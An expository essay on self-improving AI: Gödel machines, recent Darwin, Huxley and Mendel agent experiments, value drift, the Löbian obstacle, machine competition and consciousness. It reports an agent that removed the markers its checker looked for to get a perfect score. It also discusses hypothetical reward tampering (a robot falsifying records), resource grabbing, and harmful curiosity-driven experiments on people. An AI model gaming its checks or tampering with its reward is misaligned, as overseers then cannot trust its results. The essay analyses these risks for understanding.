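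The Gödel machine took longer to implement. Schmidhuber and his colleague Bas Steunebrink published further work on it in 2012, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that no feasible implementation was achieved until language models could act as capable agents. The researchers who then built working versions dropped the requirement for proofs.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argued that in practice nobody can prove that a change to such a system will help. Giving a coding agent a new testing tool sounds useful, but the tool may confuse the agent's language model. Their system therefore tests changes by experiment. It starts with one agent, made up of a fixed language model and Python code that gives it tools for running commands and editing files. The agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The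 new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive. Any archived version can become the next parent, but those with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be chosen.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot test, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned to edit files more precisely, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes to the agents, the gains tapered off early. This is some evidence that better agents are better at improving agents.

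Schmidhuber co-authored the next version, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between the Darwin machine's scores for its agents and the best results among their descendants was only 0.29. The Huxley machine rates an agent by the pooled results of its whole family line, which raised the correlation to 0.78. On the full set of 500 tasks, it improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4%.

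The weak correlation is directly relevant to Chalmers's thesis, because one way he thought it might fail was if more intelligent systems were not better designers. In this experiment, the agents that performed better were only modestly better ancestors. However, all the agents shared the same underlying models, so the experiment covers a very small part of what Chalmers meant by intelligence.

Wang and colleagues also proved that perfect knowledge of how well each family line will turn out would be enough to reproduce the original Gödel machine's decisions, if tests are repeatable and searching for proofs uses no resources. The second condition excludes the problem that made the original impractical, and the Huxley machine has only an estimate of each line's prospects. The team, which includes Schmidhuber, calls the reliance on formal proofs "practically challenging", a much milder claim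 than "almost there".

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a successor without Schmidhuber as an author, followed in August 2026. It lets the agent compare several of its own attempts, or its attempt and another agent's at the same task, before it edits itself. The agent scored 78.3% on 60 tasks, against 73.3% for the Huxley method with the same model and budget, a difference of three tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited how many independent runs they could report.

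*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the three systems' final scores together. Adding the starting scores gives a different impression:

| System | Language model | Start | End | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin (Zhang and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| Huxley (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 56.7% | 28% |
| Mendel (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B | 68.3% | 78.3% | 32% |

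The gain from self-improvement shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10, but stays at around a third of the tasks the first agent failed. Whether these are diminishing returns depends on the scale, as Chalmers had warned, and the budgets and task sets differ too much to settle the question from these figures. The starting score rose by 48 points, presumably because other people had trained better language models. None of the three systems retrains its own model, though Wang and colleagues name that as a next step. The Darwin machine also cannot change its rules for picking parents, although *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes newer systems, including Hyperagents, that can edit their own procedure for making changes.

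### Proofs written by machines

Proof may come back into use, because language models can now write proofs for a computer to check. People have rarely proved large programs correct because the work takes experts years. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

This weakens one objection to the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's design works with any proof searcher as long as a reliable routine checks the proofs, and a language model that writes plausible proofs avoids most of the blind search that made the fixed overhead so large. The most promising case is a rewrite that makes a subroutine faster without changing its output, because the claim to be proved is a precise one about code.

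But a Gödel machine must also prove that the rewrite will earn it more reward than continuing to search. For that it needs true axioms about its environment and, if a neural network makes its decisions, about how the network will behave after the change. A proof that a program never crashes with a memory error provides neither kind of axiom, so it is still just as hard to prove that the testing tool that might confuse a language model would be useful.

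Self-improvement is happening on a larger scale at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. This is closer to Good's idea than the three Gödel-style systems are, because the research produces new models and not just new tools for existing models.

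## Whether machines would keep their values, and whether they would be conscious

A machine that improves itself may end up with different goals. Chalmers wrote that even if people build a first AI with values they approve of, nothing guarantees that those values will survive to AI++. In a crisis, saving the world might require building a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right. Even if every machine tries to pass on its values, the design process may have unforeseen consequences.

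Machines could harm humans even if their values did not become hostile. Chalmers did not expect humans to survive in the long run if a powerful machine valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence. A machine that valued the fulfilment of human values would pose a different risk, because it could succeed by changing what humans value.

### Intelligence and values

This worry assumes that a machine can become more intelligent without its values improving. Chalmers traced that assumption to David Hume, who thought a perfectly rational being could have any values. Immanuel Kant thought some values were more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if more intelligent beings are more rational, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". But people would find it harder to control the values of later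 machines, since a more intelligent successor might reject its predecessor's values as irrational. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but wasn't certain. He noted that Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, and that an intelligent machine could lack this kind of rationality.

The Gödel machine is a clear example of a Humean design, because designers can swap one utility function for another without changing the proof searcher. Nothing about finding proofs favours kind goals over cruel ones. But nobody has shown that this design can reach superintelligence. Chalmers also pointed out that other AIs, and perhaps human minds, may not separate goals from reasoning in this way.

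### What the proof requirement protects

Schmidhuber answers the worry about lost values with the rule that a Gödel machine may adopt a new utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old. Suppose the machine earns reward for curing patients. A version that no longer aimed at cures would presumably cure fewer people, so the machine could not prove the switch worthwhile. Chalmers discussed a similar ideal, "provably friendly AI", in which designers prove that a machine and all its successors will keep certain benign values. He thought it optimistic to expect the first AI to come about that way, but still worth aiming for.

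The guarantee covers only the utility function the designers wrote down, which in the standard version is a sum of reward signals that arrive as bits in the machine's memory. Schmidhuber gives a sample axiom under which total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits both read 1, and he assumes that only external inputs can change those bits. This stops the machine from writing the 1s into its own memory, but it could still act on the outside world so that the right input arrives. A hospital robot might get more reward by feeding false records to whatever sends the signal than by curing patients. If it could prove this, a rewrite that made it falsify records would pass the test, and its utility function would not have changed.

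Schmidhuber wrote that in some environments a machine maximises reward "by becoming dumb". It repeats one action that stimulates its pleasure centre, and may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He called such environments uninteresting. But any environment where a machine can get at the source of its own reward may be like this, and a machine much more intelligent than its designers is more likely to get at it. Something similar happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its developers wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have used their tools, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for.

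A machine can also do harm without any tampering. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a life of 100 years proves that it will raise its total reward by spending 10 of them building faster hardware from the physical resources around it, and then does so. Others' need for those resources doesn't affect the proof unless the utility function gives weight to other uses of them.

False axioms would also undermine the guarantee. Schmidhuber conceded that real hardware makes errors, so a realistic Gödel machine could at best prove that a statement holds with some probability. Small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the utility function, the original function would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

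### Trusting a successor

A machine that acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor that does the same, even if its axioms are true and its goal is well chosen. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that approve the construction of agents with very similar designs and goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward version of their model runs into this difficulty, which is called the Löbian obstacle.

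The name comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". One might expect T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, which would amount to T vouching for its own proofs. Löb showed that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. If T could prove this for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent T can do that.

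This matters because a machine cannot work out in advance everything its successor will do. The natural argument for building the successor is that it will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves will be true. But if the successor also uses T, then by Löb's theorem the present machine cannot prove within T that the successor's proofs will be reliable for decisions nobody has worked out yet.

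Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explicitly applied this to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine that considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms cannot prove that those axioms are consistent. It could accept successors with weaker axioms, but then its axioms would get weaker with every rewrite. A machine that started seven levels above standard set theory could justify only seven rewrites this way.

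They also found a problem with the comparison between rewriting and carrying on. A machine that carries on still relies on its own proof checker, and if its axioms were inconsistent, that checker could accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine cannot prove its axioms consistent, so it cannot rule this out and cannot prove that the rewrite is strictly better.

This does not prove that Gödel machines never rewrite themselves. Fallenstein and Soares used a simplified model, in which the agent makes one observation and one choice, to show that their own method of justifying successors "does not go through for Gödel machines". Some rewrites seem to escape both problems. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best strategy is to keep pressing a lever, but the initial software first spends a long time on preparations that earn nothing. A short proof can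 show that the machine should start pressing now, because no lucky accident could earn more than the maximum and every further step of preparation loses reward.

But a machine that only presses a lever no longer needs proofs. An intelligence explosion depends on rewrites that produce a successor that keeps improving itself, and those rewrites require trust in the successor. Schmidhuber had seen it as a strength of his design that one proof covers all later rewrites, but Löb's theorem makes that kind of proof hard to get.

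Adding an axiom that the successor's proofs are true does not help, because it makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this problem with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is for somebody to press a certain button, no matter when. If the agent waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting looks safe. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button.

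One partial remedy is an endless series of theories, each of which can trust the next about statements that are checkable up to any given time, such as whether the AI has destroyed the world by then. Another is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, and sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. Schmidhuber's machine also uses expected utilities, but it draws its conclusions about them by ordinary proof, so it does not automatically avoid the obstacle. Probabilistic systems can also have problems of their own. Fallenstein and Soares report that one such system, designed to get around the obstacle, is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

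### Competition between machines

Schmidhuber wrote that attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He expected that once somebody published a practical recipe for self-improving AI, users would give it many different goals, some of them in conflict with human goals. The machines would then compete, and the laws of physics and the supply of resources would determine which utility functions helped their machines to multiply. The survivors would define in hindsight what is moral, because only survivors promote their values.

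All of this is a forecast except the last sentence, which is an ethical claim. The forecast has some support. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

However, the forecast requires the recipe for a practical system to become public. The published Gödel machine is not practical, and whoever builds a practical system can keep the code secret. The forecast also requires that no early system stops the others. Chalmers thought an AI+ might be able to do that, and in the symposium the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed deliberately building an "AI Nanny" to block further AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers replied that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence,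 so more intelligent rivals would probably exist by the time it was ready. This reply supports Schmidhuber's forecast only if several projects are close together. If one project were years ahead, its system's utility function might never face competition.

Robin Hanson suggested that law and contracts could keep the peace between people and machines, as they do between generations. Chalmers doubted that machines far more powerful than people would have much reason to respect human law, and he mentioned what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones.

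It is also unclear how strongly competition would select for particular values. Almost any long-term goal gives a machine a reason to survive and gather resources, so a machine devoted to human welfare would do these things too. Its only disadvantage would be the resources it used on people. That might decide a close contest, but a machine with a comfortable lead could help people and stay ahead.

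If the ethical claim means only that the survivors' moral opinions will be the ones still in circulation, it is true, but it does not follow that those opinions are right. A government that killed its opponents and wrote the schoolbooks would also define morality in hindsight, and few people would say that made the killing moral. The claim also does not answer Chalmers, who was talking about disaster "relative to our values", because a world can be a disaster by our values even if everyone left in it approves. He did allow that replacing humans with other systems might be objectively good, if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. That would be a reason to welcome the survivors for what they are like, not for having won.

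### Goals that machines choose for themselves

Users might not choose all the goals. Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on artificial curiosity, which leads a machine to invent problems of its own. The agent stores its history of observations and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. On top of any reward from outside, it gets an internal reward for compression progress:

internal reward = C(old) − C(new)

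Here C(old) and C(new) are the numbers of bits needed to encode the same history before and after the agent's latest learning. If videos of falling apples take up 1,000,000 bits, and learning the regularities of gravity reduces this to 600,000, the agent's reward is 400,000. The agent gets no reward for observing random noise, because no amount of learning will compress it, and soon gets none for observing a blank wall, because there is nothing left to learn. The agent therefore does best by seeking out patterns that it does not know yet but can learn. Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains much of science, art and humour.

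Schmidhuber admits that goals a machine chooses for itself may conflict with ours. A proof requirement would help little, because the machine could keep its utility function while the things it pursued changed with everything it learned. The function also gives people no special protection. The machine would have reason to attend to them only while it could still learn something from them, and some informative experiments on people would be harmful.

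### Self-awareness and experience

Whether such machines would be conscious affects how people ought to treat them. Chalmers wrote that if the AIs in a simulated world were conscious, switching it off would be "a form of genocide". Consciousness also affects what a world of surviving machines would be worth, since he regarded it as central to the meaning and value of human lives.

Schmidhuber's account of self-awareness in the 2012 article again relies on compression. A good compressor gives short codes to things that come up often. The agent is involved in all its own actions and observations, so the compressor benefits from having a code, or symbol, for the agent. In a neural network this might be a pattern of activity, and when something activates the pattern, one could call the agent self-aware. On this account, self-awareness is not mysterious but a by-product of compressing experience,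 and general intelligence does not require consciousness as an extra ingredient.

Schmidhuber had given consciousness a bigger role in the Gödel machine paper. He complained that nobody had shown consciousness to be useful for solving problems, and he offered his machine as a "technical justification" of it. The machine was "conscious" in the sense that it could inspect and modify all its own behaviour, and he thought this was what made it optimal. The two accounts are compatible, but mainly because they use the word differently. A machine could have full access to its own code without having a compressed symbol for itself, or have the symbol without full access.

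Both accounts are about functions. A self-symbol might explain why a machine refers to itself, keeps track of its body and plans its own future, but it would not explain why any of this comes with experience. Chalmers calls consciousness a "further fact", meaning that someone could know everything about a system's physical structure without knowing everything about what it experiences. He illustrates this with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist in a black-and-white room who knows all about the physical processes of colour vision but not what it is like to see red. Someone who had read every line of a machine's code, including the part that produces the self-symbol, would similarly not know what, if anything, the machine experiences.

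Chalmers, however, thinks machines could be conscious. He imagines chips replacing a person's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what its neuron did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take the person from full experience to none. If it faded, the person would at some stage have only very faint experiences while insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain throughout.

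That argument applies only to systems organised like a conscious brain. A Gödel machine, or a network that has learned a self-symbol, may be organised quite differently, so it could lack consciousness even if Chalmers is right that replacing neurons with chips preserves it.

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers discusses consciousness in response to Brown, Dennett and Kurzweil, the three contributors who had concentrated on it. He does not answer Schmidhuber on the subject, but his answer to Dennett suggests what he might have said. Dennett denies that there is any gap between physical processes and consciousness, and wondered why the argument about chips had not led Chalmers to the same view. Chalmers replied that the argument shows only that brains and their silicon copies are on a par, so if it is puzzling why neurons produce experience, it is just as puzzling why chips would. The same reply applies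 to Schmidhuber's self-symbol. The self-symbol removes the mystery only for someone who already agrees with Dennett that there is no gap, and the theory of compression gives no independent reason to agree.
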